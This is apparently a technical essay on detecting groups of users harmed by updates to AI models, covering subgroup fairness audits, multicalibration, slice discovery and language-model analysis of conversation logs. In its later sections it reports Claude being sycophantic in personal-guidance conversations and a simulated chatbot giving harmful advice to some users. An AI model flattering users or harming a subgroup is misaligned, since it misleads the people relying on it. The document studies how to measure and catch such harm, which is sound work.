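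The class of rules must be limited because otherwise every imperfect system would fail the audit, since the people the system failed are a group with a 100% failure rate. Multiplying by the share keeps the search from selecting groups too small to measure.

In an A/B test with equal arms, a monitor can turn this into an ordinary prediction task. Users who succeeded with the old checkpoint score +2, those who succeeded with the new one score −2, and those who failed score 0. A group's average score estimates its loss. In the harmed slice, 800 of 1,000 users succeeded with the old checkpoint and 600 of 1,000 with the new one, so the scores total 1,600 − 1,200 = 400. Dividing by all 100,000 users gives 0.004, which is again 0.40 percentage points. The worst group is the one whose rule best includes users with positive scores and excludes those with negative scores, and standard machine-learning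 methods can search for such a rule.

### Hard in theory, often feasible in practice

Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a known problem, weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner finds a rule that predicts a yes-or-no outcome somewhat better than guessing, whenever the class contains such a rule. It is "agnostic" because it does not assume that any rule fits the data well.

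Suppose a system approves half of all applicants but 70% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. Predicting approval for that group and rejection for everyone else is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, a rule that predicts the system's decisions better than chance divides people into two groups, at least one of which has an approval rate that differs from the overall rate.

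The equivalence implies that auditing is hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve the learning problem efficiently on all possible data, even for combinations of yes-or-no attributes or weighted sums. But learning methods often work on real data, and wherever they do, the monitor can use them to audit. The monitor can check any group that the search finds. If the search finds nothing, either there is no such group or the method missed it.

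The experiments in the original paper used data on 1,994 US communities and a classifier that predicted which had high rates of violent crime. Weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race, defined the groups. In each round, the algorithm used linear regression to find the group with the most unequal false positives, then retrained the classifier with a penalty for that inequality. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 to about 21% error with no unfairness. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 25-point gap in false positive rates for a group that makes up a tenth of the data.

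Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, extended the experiments to four datasets. On three of them, a classifier trained to be fair on each attribute separately was much more unfair to subgroups than one trained to be fair to every group in the class. They also checked the regression method against an exhaustive search of 400 groups based on two attributes. At first 61% of these groups had an unfairness above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none was above 0.0028. That is reassuring for two attributes, but an exhaustive check is impractical for 18. On a dataset about incomes, the procedure had not converged after 180,000 rounds.

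### Finding and patching wrong predictions

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply a similar idea to models that predict probabilities. A model is multiaccurate if, for every group in the class above a minimum size,

|average prediction in the group − actual rate in the group| ≤ α

where α is the permitted error. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires the predictions to be right at each level too. Among members of a group who get a prediction of 70%, about 70% should succeed. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of success, but the model predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the rest. Its predictions are accurate on average but not calibrated.

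An algorithm can make a model multiaccurate by repeatedly finding a group whose average prediction is wrong and shifting the predictions for all its members. Suppose a monitor predicts that every user will keep the old checkpoint's 80% success rate, then compares that prediction with the new checkpoint's results. The four kinds of user below are equally common, the class contains only the rules "lives in Brazil" and "has an old phone", and α is two percentage points.

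| Step | Brazil, old phone | Brazil, new phone | Elsewhere, old phone | Elsewhere, new phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial forecast | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lower Brazil by 10 points | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Lower old phones by 5 points | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Raise Brazil by 2.5 points | 67.5% | 72.5% | 75% | 80% |
| Actual success rate | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The patch for old phones also changed the average forecast for Brazil, so Brazil needs a second patch. The loop then stops, because the forecasts for Brazil and for old phones are both within two points of the actual 70%. But the forecast for Brazilians with old phones is still 7.5 points too high, because no rule in the class describes that group. If the monitor adds a rule for it, five more patches bring all three groups within two points.

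The loop always ends because each patch reduces the average squared distance between the forecasts and the true rates by at least α² times the group's share of users. That distance has a limited starting value, so the number of patches is at most of the order of 1/(α² × smallest share).

Patching changes the forecast but not the assistant, so it doesn't help the users who were harmed. It does give the monitor a list of groups for which the old success rate no longer holds.

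In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the original model's errors, rather than checking groups one by one. If the simple model succeeds on fresh data, it has identified a group for which the original model needs correcting. Their method improved accuracy for groups such as black women without using race or gender as inputs, because other features were correlated with race and gender.

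Multicalibration needs more work because the algorithm must check each range of predictions within each group, and every patch moves people between ranges. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this repeated sorting as a practical obstacle. However, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration barely reduces predictive accuracy. Equalising false positive rates can reduce accuracy a lot, as in the crime data, because groups may really differ in how often the predicted event occurs.

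### Forecasts for a changing system

Online versions of multicalibration update the forecasts as each result arrives, without assuming that the users or the checkpoint stay the same. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) reports that the best known methods have a total error over T forecasts that grows roughly as

T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups)

The number of groups has little effect on this bound, which rises by only about a fifth when going from 16,175 groups to a million. But the average error per forecast shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of forecasts, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many forecasts. A harm that lasts for only one five-hour checkpoint can also go unnoticed in the total.

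An online forecast that adapts well can make harm harder to notice. If a group's success rate falls from 80% to 60% and its forecast soon drops to match, the forecast is accurate again and an audit of its errors finds nothing. The monitor should therefore watch for falls in the forecasts themselves, or compare the forecasts with results from a holdout.

### Confidence bounds for every group at once

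In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to calculate limits on how badly a model performs in any group of a class. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement. For each sample, the auditor computes how far every group's result moves from its original value, adjusts for group size, and records the largest movement. The value that this largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the samples sets the margin of error for all the groups together. As with random relabelling, this margin can be narrower than Bonferroni's when groups overlap.

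In one example, a model gave ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The input ran from 0 to 5, and the groups were the 1,275 intervals whose endpoints were multiples of 0.1. With 4,000 data points, Cherian and Candès found with 95% confidence that the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. The guarantee depends on having enough data. In simulations, bounds intended to hold 90% of the time held 81% to 87% with 400 data points or fewer, and 88% to 91% with 1,600.

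They also offer a method for flagging harmed groups, which limits the false discovery rate instead. They applied it to data on 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false positive rate at least five points above average. Earlier work had found a high rate for African-American defendants as a whole, and this audit narrowed the problem to the younger ones.

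### What a clean audit means

The data needed for an audit depends on how flexible the rules are. Statisticians measure this by the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. For weighted sums of d attributes it is d + 1, even though there are infinitely many such rules. Kearns and colleagues show that estimating share × loss to within ε for every group takes data roughly in proportion to

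VC dimension / ε²

Doubling the number of attributes therefore roughly doubles the data needed, although it squares the number of possible combinations.

Suppose the assistant has 50,000 users per arm and the monitor applies a Bonferroni correction. With 16,175 groups, the test has 80% power to detect a loss of about 11 points in a group with 2% of users. With all 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of 100 attributes, the loss would have to be about 33 points for the same power, or the test would need about eight times as many users to detect an 11-point loss. These increases are modest for so many groups, but no computer could check all the groups one by one.

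A clean audit can therefore show only that no group in the class above a certain size has lost more than a certain amount. If the auditor limits each group's share of users multiplied by its loss to 0.4 points, a group with 10% of users can lose up to 4 points and a group with 2% can lose up to 20. In a group with 0.5% of users, the success rate could fall from 80% to zero. Bounds that account for each group's uncertainty protect small groups better, but they also become very wide for the smallest ones. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes reporting confidence intervals for this reason. The audit supports an even weaker claim if the auditor used a learning method that might have missed the worst group.

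### Cost and benefit in practice

The largest reported use of multicalibration is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of attributes and finds the groups itself. Each round trains decision trees to correct the previous round's predictions, and training stops when accuracy on separate data no longer improves. In A/B tests, the method did better on 24 of 27 models than a standard correction that ignores groups. With 1,000 groups, it added about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

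Researchers disagree about whether such methods are worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* cites earlier tests in which recalibrating a model for everyone sometimes gave better results for subgroups than holding back data for a separate multicalibration step. Tax and colleagues dispute this, but their results partly support it and show that the case for multicalibration depends heavily on the algorithm. Across 11 public datasets, simple recalibration reduced the worst group's calibration error by an average of 10%, the original multicalibration algorithm by only 1%, and their new method by 56%.

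The method improved predictions at Meta, but the researchers did not measure harm to users. They also warn that the method can make predictions worse if conditions change after training, which is a serious drawback for a continuously optimised system.

Labels can cost more than computing, especially when expert reviewers provide them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) presents methods for measuring and correcting multicalibration using cheaper, less reliable labels.

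### Objections

An operator who chooses the class can pass the audit by leaving out the attribute that defines the harmed group. The experiment on the crime data, for example, left out gender. Operators can partly address this by publishing the class before the audit and letting outsiders propose more groups, as bias bounties do. Including many attributes also helps, because some may be correlated with a missing one. Tax and colleagues found that engineers struggled to define groups to protect, so listing attributes may be more realistic than listing groups.

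A second objection is that accurate predictions don't make people better off. A model can predict thumbs-up ratings perfectly for every group while the assistant encourages some users to gamble. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration doesn't correct unfairness already present in the data. The better approach for a monitor is to compare a harm metric between randomly assigned arms and search for groups that do worse in one of them, which doesn't require predictions.

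The search may also find a group that is hard to interpret, such as people for whom a weighted sum of 18 attributes exceeds 0.3. Kearns and colleagues suggest keeping the rules simple so that people can interpret them. Cherian and Candès suggest using part of the data to build a decision tree, whose branches describe groups in readable terms, and testing those groups on the rest. Even an unreadable rule identifies the group's members, so the operator can confirm the loss on new users who fit the rule, return them to the old checkpoint, and read their conversations to find out what went wrong.

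## Finding harmed groups when the relevant feature was never recorded

If the harmed 2% share a trait that the operator never recorded, a search of recorded attributes will probably miss them. The trait may still show in what they send the system, such as photos, recordings or messages. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who named this problem hidden stratification, tried three ways of finding hidden groups in medical images. They found that a model's performance on a clinically important subset could differ from its overall performance by up to 20%.

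One way is for an expert to decide which subtypes matter and label them in the test data. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. A model had detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle fractures (6% of cases) and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thighbone (13% of cases). Labelling takes a lot of expert time and can't reveal a subtype that the expert didn't think of.

An error audit starts from the model's mistakes instead. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model that looked for collapsed lungs in a public collection of chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model could therefore do well by recognising the tube. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall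 AUROC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The model therefore did better on patients who were already being treated, even though an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

The researchers also used a standard clustering algorithm to group the images by the model's embedding of each one (the numbers that represent it). They then compared a cluster that had many errors with one that had few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a doctor comparing the two would probably have spotted the difference. The method was little use on X-rays of limbs. Metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, although the model did far better on images with implants (0.98) than on worn joints (0.76).

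### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods build on the clustering approach. Most of them follow these steps:

1. Represent every input by an embedding, so that similar inputs lie close together.
2. Group inputs that are both similar and badly handled.
3. Describe what the members of each group have in common.
4. Check on other data whether the model really does badly on everything that fits the description.

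In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) automated the first three steps. For photos, their method uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. For chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, they trained comparable models on doctors' reports.

Domino assumes that every input belongs to one of 25 clusters. Each cluster has a share of the inputs, a typical range of embeddings, a mix of correct labels and a mix of predictions. For a given input, Domino calculates a weight for every cluster:

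weight = share × fit of the embedding × (frequency of this label × frequency of this prediction)^γ

Domino divides each cluster's weight by the sum of the weights to get the probability that the input belongs to that cluster. It then recalculates each cluster's properties from its probable members, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

The exponent γ sets how much the outcome counts compared with similarity. Suppose a model calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung normal, and the image could belong to either of two equally large clusters, A and B. In both, 90% of patients have a collapsed lung, but the model calls 10% of the images in A normal and 60% of those in B. The image's embedding fits A five times as well as B. If γ is 0, the image has a 17% chance of belonging to B. If γ is 1, the chance is 55%, and at 10, the value Eyuboglu and colleagues used, it is almost 100%. A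 high value makes sense because an embedding of 128 numbers can easily favour one cluster by a factor of millions, so the outcome would hardly count if γ were low. They suggest lowering γ if the slices seem to have nothing in common, and raising it if the model turns out to do well on them.

Domino reports the clusters whose predictions differ most from the correct labels. It would pick cluster B, where 90% of patients have a collapsed lung but the model finds one in only 40%. To describe the cluster, it averages the members' embeddings, subtracts the average for the most common class, and searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

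Other methods differ mainly in which embedding they use and how they take account of errors. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, which also trains the model to do well on the worst of the clusters it finds. This raised accuracy on the worst hidden subclass by up to 22 points without any subclass labels. *The Spotlight* (2021) describes a direct search for regions with large errors. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues introduced PlaneSpot in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), reasoning that clusters are easier to find in two dimensions than in hundreds.

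| Method | Embedding | How it forms slices |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The model's own | Compresses the embedding, usually to one or two numbers, and clusters each class separately |
| Spotlight | The model's own | Finds the region with the largest average error that holds at least 2% of the data, then looks for another |
| Domino | A separate model's, such as CLIP's | Fits clusters to similarity, labels and predictions together |
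| PlaneSpot | The model's own | Compresses the embedding to two numbers, adds the model's confidence as a third, and clusters the result |

The harmed slice in the running example contains 2% of users, so it would only just reach Spotlight's usual minimum size. Spotlight also uses only the size of the errors, so it can group missed cases with false alarms, which Domino tends to separate.

### How often the methods succeed

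To test a method for finding harmed groups, researchers need data in which the badly served slices are already known. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photos, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. In each, a model was at least ten points less accurate on a slice that the researchers had labelled. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a clue that the model relied on, such as a chest drain, and some had many wrong labels.

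Domino found the slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods did so in less than a quarter. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, which is a problem for anyone looking for small groups. On photos, Domino's top description was the slice's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of slice. When the model relied on a misleading clue, sorting the photos into missed cases, false alarms and correct answers worked better than Domino, so a monitor should try that first.

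A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as *The Spotlight* also warns.

In real data, nobody knows every slice on which a model does badly, so when a method reports an unexpected slice, it could be a real failure or a false alarm. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial images of coloured shapes. They gave a classifier wrong labels for certain combinations, such as images with both a square and a circle, so that it learned to fail on those. Across 100 such set-ups, PlaneSpot was competitive with earlier methods and often better. But these classifiers were almost always wrong on the chosen combinations and almost always right on everything else. A harmed slice in a real product is likely to be much less distinct. In the running example, the harmed slice still gets a good result 60% of the time.

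### What people conclude from a slice

Someone usually has to look at a slice and decide what its members share. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 15 computer science students could do this. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photos containing an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli, that a model was supposed to detect. Some sets came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the student described a group of photos on which the model seemed to do badly.

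The researchers then looked for other photos that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on those photos than on photos of the object in general. Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photos, 73% of those based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

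A description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photos in a slice. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each of these slices, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of them.

Plumb and colleagues explain that a slice can mislead when it leaves out the cases a model handles correctly. Suppose a model gets 90% of photos of zebras with people right. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees only those photos will conclude that the model always fails when people stand near zebras. A monitor who reads 20 bad conversations about tax could make the same mistake if the slice leaves out hundreds of good ones.

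### Starting from concepts, guesses or a few examples

Some newer methods remove the need to interpret clusters afterwards. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derive the answer from them. It finds the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers and groups the errors by those concepts.

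On four image datasets with known problem groups, an average of 78% to 100% of the ten most typical members of the method's best-matching slice belonged to the right group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. The concepts can also correct a plausible but incomplete explanation. In one slice, the model had mistaken land birds in front of a lake for water birds. The background alone couldn't explain the errors, because the model recognised about 80% of land birds on water. It had also misjudged the birds' size, and 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

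The method requires training a special model on labelled concepts, so someone must already have listed the relevant concept. It also ranks very small slices lower, treating them as less informative. Anyone using it to protect small groups would have to change that ranking.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first uses a language model to propose conditions that could confuse an object detector, such as a person partly hiding a bicycle. The language model draws on general knowledge and captions of the images. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps the conditions for which errors become more common as the score rises. The main version of this test uses the steepest rise in any stretch of the data, which chance can easily produce, but a version based on p-values worked about equally well.

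The researchers compared the method with HiBug2, which combines simple tags such as "bicycle" and "at night". They tested both on errors that annotators had spent 1,500 hours matching to problems defined by experts. The new method produced 102 slices; 74% of them corresponded to one of those problems, and together they covered 90% of the problems. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices; 36% of them corresponded to a problem, and together they covered 71% of the problems. The test was easier than real monitoring because the researchers had removed errors that matched none of the problems.

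Most of the method's success came from general knowledge. On average, 62% of a slice's top ten examples were correct with general knowledge alone, 21% with the captions alone, and 73% with both. The method may therefore be best at finding failures that an informed person would expect. It would probably miss a failure like the one in simulations by Williams and colleagues, where a chatbot gave harmful advice to people who like red.

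If a monitor already has a few examples of a problem, people can help find the rest. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on examples a person had labelled, then repeatedly asked the person to label the cases where the classifier was least certain. They tested this on online comments, using embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1. On several slices, 2% to 10% of the available labels were enough for competitive accuracy. In the best case, the classifier was 85.8% accurate at recognising comments that had drawn "disagree" reactions, after a person had labelled 250 of 12,504 comments.

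The result varied with the slice. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians, but up to 1,000 labels brought little improvement for some slices based on readers' reactions. Comments that make people sad may have fewer words in common than comments about a religion. People in distress express themselves in many ways, so recognising them will probably take more labels too. Accuracy is a poor measure for a slice with 2% of users, because a classifier that never assigns anyone to the slice is 98% accurate.

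Sometimes people know which attribute matters, but the records don't include it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in medical imaging with a method called CAPRA, which estimates attributes such as the patient's age or the sharpness of the image from the image itself. It then corrects its confidence in those estimates using a small set of images whose attributes are known. Suppose the model gives an image an 85% probability of being blurred, but only 70% of the images it labelled as blurred in the known set were blurred. If CAPRA gives both figures equal weight, it uses a probability of 77.5%. CAPRA then compares error rates between the estimated groups.

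Li and colleagues also used these estimates to help train models to be more accurate for the groups they served worst. They combined CAPRA with five training methods on three datasets, and accuracy for the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, by 1 to 18 points. But accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell in four combinations, once by 8.5 points. CAPRA can fill gaps in the records only for attributes that someone has listed.

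### Features the embedding leaves out

The main objection to searching embeddings is that a model learns to ignore details that don't help with its task. A model that detects lung disease should give the same answer whichever X-ray machine took the picture, so its embedding may contain little information about the machine. If an unusual machine still causes errors, the affected images may be scattered across the embedding rather than clustered.

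Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) make this argument in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* and propose clustering the raw signal instead. They split each image into coarse patterns and fine detail, measure the strength of each level of detail, and group images whose strength profiles have similar shapes. These profiles reflect properties such as sharpness and sensor noise. They trained models on images from one hospital and tested them on three other collections.

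For fluid around the lungs in one of these collections, the worst group had an AUROC of 0.645. Grouping the same images by age, sex or camera angle gave AUROCs between 0.824 and 0.863, so none of the recorded attributes revealed the problem. However, the worst group was made up of leftovers, all the images whose profiles were too unusual to fit into a cluster of at least ten. In another collection, the model did slightly better than average on the leftovers for two of the three diseases. On images from the hospital that supplied the training data, its performance on the leftovers did not stand out.

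The results show that properties of the raw signal can reveal failures that standard attributes miss. Embeddings might also have revealed these failures, but Halimi and colleagues didn't compare their method with Domino or similar methods. They compared it with recorded attributes and with two detectors of unusual images.

Other experiments support the objection more directly. In tests on photos, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino did nearly 15 points worse with the tested model's own embedding than with one from CLIP or another general model. Similarly, on photos of celebrities, GEORGE did much worse than training with the true subclass labels when it used the model's own embedding, but almost as well when it used a general one.

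The model's own embedding did relatively well when the model relied on a misleading clue. A model that uses chest drains to recognise collapsed lungs has to represent the drains. Likewise, a chatbot that treats users differently if they like red must represent that preference, whereas a general text embedding may group users by topic and barely reflect it. A monitor therefore has reason to search a general embedding for features the model ignores and the model's own embedding for features it has learned to use.

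A general embedding can also represent some groups poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that embeddings trained on captioned images from the web can reflect social biases, and ask whether searches that use them are less likely to find some underrepresented groups. If a product serves a group badly because the group is rare in web data, the search could miss the group for the same reason.

### Slices that are not real problems

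Clustering algorithms return clusters whether or not the data contain meaningful groups. Some slices mix unrelated errors, and results can depend heavily on how researchers set up the search. On a standard set of bird photos, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Domino's ten most typical examples were all correct, but Konforti and colleagues found that only 53% were correct for an ordinary model. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues made the problem groups as rare in the search data as in the training data, while those groups are much more common in the data the dataset's creators supply for such tests.

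Using too few clusters also hides a small harmed group inside a larger cluster, while using too many leaves each cluster with too few members to test. It helps to repeat the search with several settings and random starting points, and to start by investigating the slices that keep reappearing.

A coherent slice can also be a group of mislabeled cases. When a radiologist rechecked the limb X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, only 60% of the images with worn joints had the label "abnormal". If a model correctly flags the others, its answers count as errors, and worn joints may look like a weakness of the model. Products have the same problem when their records of what users do are wrong. For example, people who read an answer on their phone and close the app may all be counted as having given up. Someone has to read some of the cases before anyone tries to fix the model.

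### Searching for harm from an update

As with recorded attributes, finding harm from an update requires searching for differences between the old and new checkpoints, not just for errors. This is simplest when both checkpoints can run on the same inputs, as in speech recognition. For example, if both checkpoints transcribe 130 of a cluster's 200 recordings correctly and 20 incorrectly, and the new one fixes 10 old errors but makes 40 new ones, the success rate falls from 85% to 70%. Searching only the new checkpoint's errors would turn up 60, with no way to separate the 40 new ones from the 20 that the old checkpoint also made.

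The monitor could adapt Domino to this task with little change. It would enter the old checkpoint's result, success or failure, in place of the correct label, and the new checkpoint's result in place of the prediction. Domino would then report the clusters in which the two success rates differ most, and the monitor would keep those where the new checkpoint did worse. Constant errors in the labels would matter less, because they affect both checkpoints. But the benchmarks described above test one model at a time, so they don't show how well this would work.

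Each user of an assistant normally experiences only one of the checkpoints. The monitor can instead cluster users by embeddings of the messages they sent before the test began, then compare the randomly assigned arms within each cluster.

This works only if the harmed users are concentrated in a few clusters. Suppose the monitor divides the 50,000 users in each arm of the running example into 50 clusters of 1,000. If one cluster contains 600 of the 1,000 harmed users in each arm, its success rate falls by 11.6 points and z is about 6, above the corrected threshold of 3.3. If it contains only 200 of them, the rate falls by 3.2 points and z is about 1.7, so the test will probably miss the harm. For an 80% chance of detection, about 42% of the cluster's members have to be harmed users. Harmed users make up only 2% of all users, so the embedding has to make them about twenty times as common in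 the cluster as they are overall.

The monitor should also keep the embedding model fixed. If each checkpoint supplied its own embeddings, every update would change the users' embeddings, and cluster 17 this week would not contain the same kind of people as cluster 17 last week. With a fixed model and saved cluster boundaries, the monitor can follow each cluster over many updates. To search the new checkpoint's embedding as well, the monitor can freeze a copy of that checkpoint and use it to represent users in both arms.

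But fixed clusters can become outdated, because a model's weak spots change as it learns. *AIA2* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) therefore searches for new slices after most rounds of training. It combines a fixed text embedding with the current model's predictions, then generates extra training examples for labels that are underrepresented in a slice. Across five text datasets, this improved results for the worst-served known group by up to 1.5 points over the best alternative. A monitor could keep one set of clusters for comparisons over time and regularly make a new set to look for new problems.

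How much confirmation a finding needs depends on how the monitor formed the clusters. If the clustering used only earlier messages, correcting for the number of clusters tested is enough. If it also used the results, as Domino does, the monitor needs later data from newly randomised users. It should assign these users to clusters by their embeddings alone. Otherwise the new sample could again leave out the successes, as in the zebra example.

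The description of a cluster needs a separate check. Suppose a cluster's loss reappears in the later data, and most of its members seem to be asking about loans. The monitor should then check whether the update also harmed people outside the cluster who ask about loans. If it did not, loans are not the explanation. The harmed users may share something less obvious, such as writing in a second language, and a fix aimed at questions about loans would not help them.

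## Finding patterns of harm in conversations and complaints

An assistant's logs can contain evidence of harm that success rates miss, such as a user thanking the assistant for a dangerous drug dose. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so operators now use language models to read them. Complaints are a much smaller source, but the people who write them have noticed that something went wrong. Either source can help a monitor find a harmed group, but counts of harm from either one need some correction to be reliable.

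### Reading the logs with a language model

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. A model first answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details. Clio turns these answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. A model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description, and Clio arranges the thousands of clusters into a hierarchy. An analyst can browse the clusters and colour them by another attribute, such as how often Claude refused.

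On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description reveals private information. These steps can also hide harm to a small group, so Anthropic skips both in safety investigations, where it can also trace results back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results.

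Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 25 times in a sample of 250,000, probably scattered across many topics. The clusters also depend on the question the model answered about each conversation. If it summarised only the topic, conversations in which the assistant treats people badly because they like red would not end up in the same cluster.

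Clio is still in use. It is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an August 2026 note on Anthropic's web page about the tool, *Clio* (2024). In 2026 Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR use it for their own studies, each on about 250,000 conversations.

Clio's privacy protections are supported by tests rather than a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) introduced a pipeline with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* explains that this prevents any single conversation from having much influence on the summaries. This is usually done by adding random noise, which has little effect on large clusters but can obscure small ones.

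Removing names protects people much less. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics, then had a language model infer each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. The model correctly inferred the demographics of people who matched its default assumptions but mislabelled the others. An operator who infers group membership from logs could therefore make the most mistakes about the least typical groups.

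### Sycophancy by topic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then judged whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

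Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, but they were only about 0.7% of all conversations. If an update doubled their rate of sycophancy to 50%, the rate across all conversations would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

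Anthropic chose to work on relationships first because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations in total. Choosing by total count favours large topics over smaller ones with higher rates of sycophancy.

Users pushed back on what Claude said in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. This helps to explain the harm, but conversations with pushback would be a poor slice for comparing checkpoints, because users are partly reacting to what the checkpoint wrote.

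Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write artificial training conversations. In a later test, models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. This test can show whether a new model has fixed old failures, but it can't show whether the model has introduced new ones, because it leaves out the conversations that earlier models handled well.

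The comparison between topics also depends on the grader being equally accurate on all of them. Anthropic checked only a small number of the grader's decisions by hand. If the grader labels respect for someone's faith as flattery, part of the 38% is grading error.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a classifier screens a million conversations for it. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. Only 0.9% of the 10,089 flags are correct. The specificity would have to be about 99.991% for half of the flags to be correct.

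The false flags also make an increase harder to detect. If an update doubled this harm, detecting the change with 80% power would take about 240,000 conversations per arm with a perfect classifier and about 20 million with the classifier in the example.

Checking only the flagged conversations with a second classifier helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, it keeps 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones. Then 45% of the flags are right, and detecting the doubling takes about 540,000 conversations per arm. In practice the two classifiers will share some mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

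Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built a two-stage detector at Microsoft. It checks an assistant's replies for eight behaviours that could lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. A lightweight classifier screens every reply, and a language model judges the suspicious ones. On test replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the detector's flags were right and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On ordinary conversations, the first stage cut calls to the language model by 97%.

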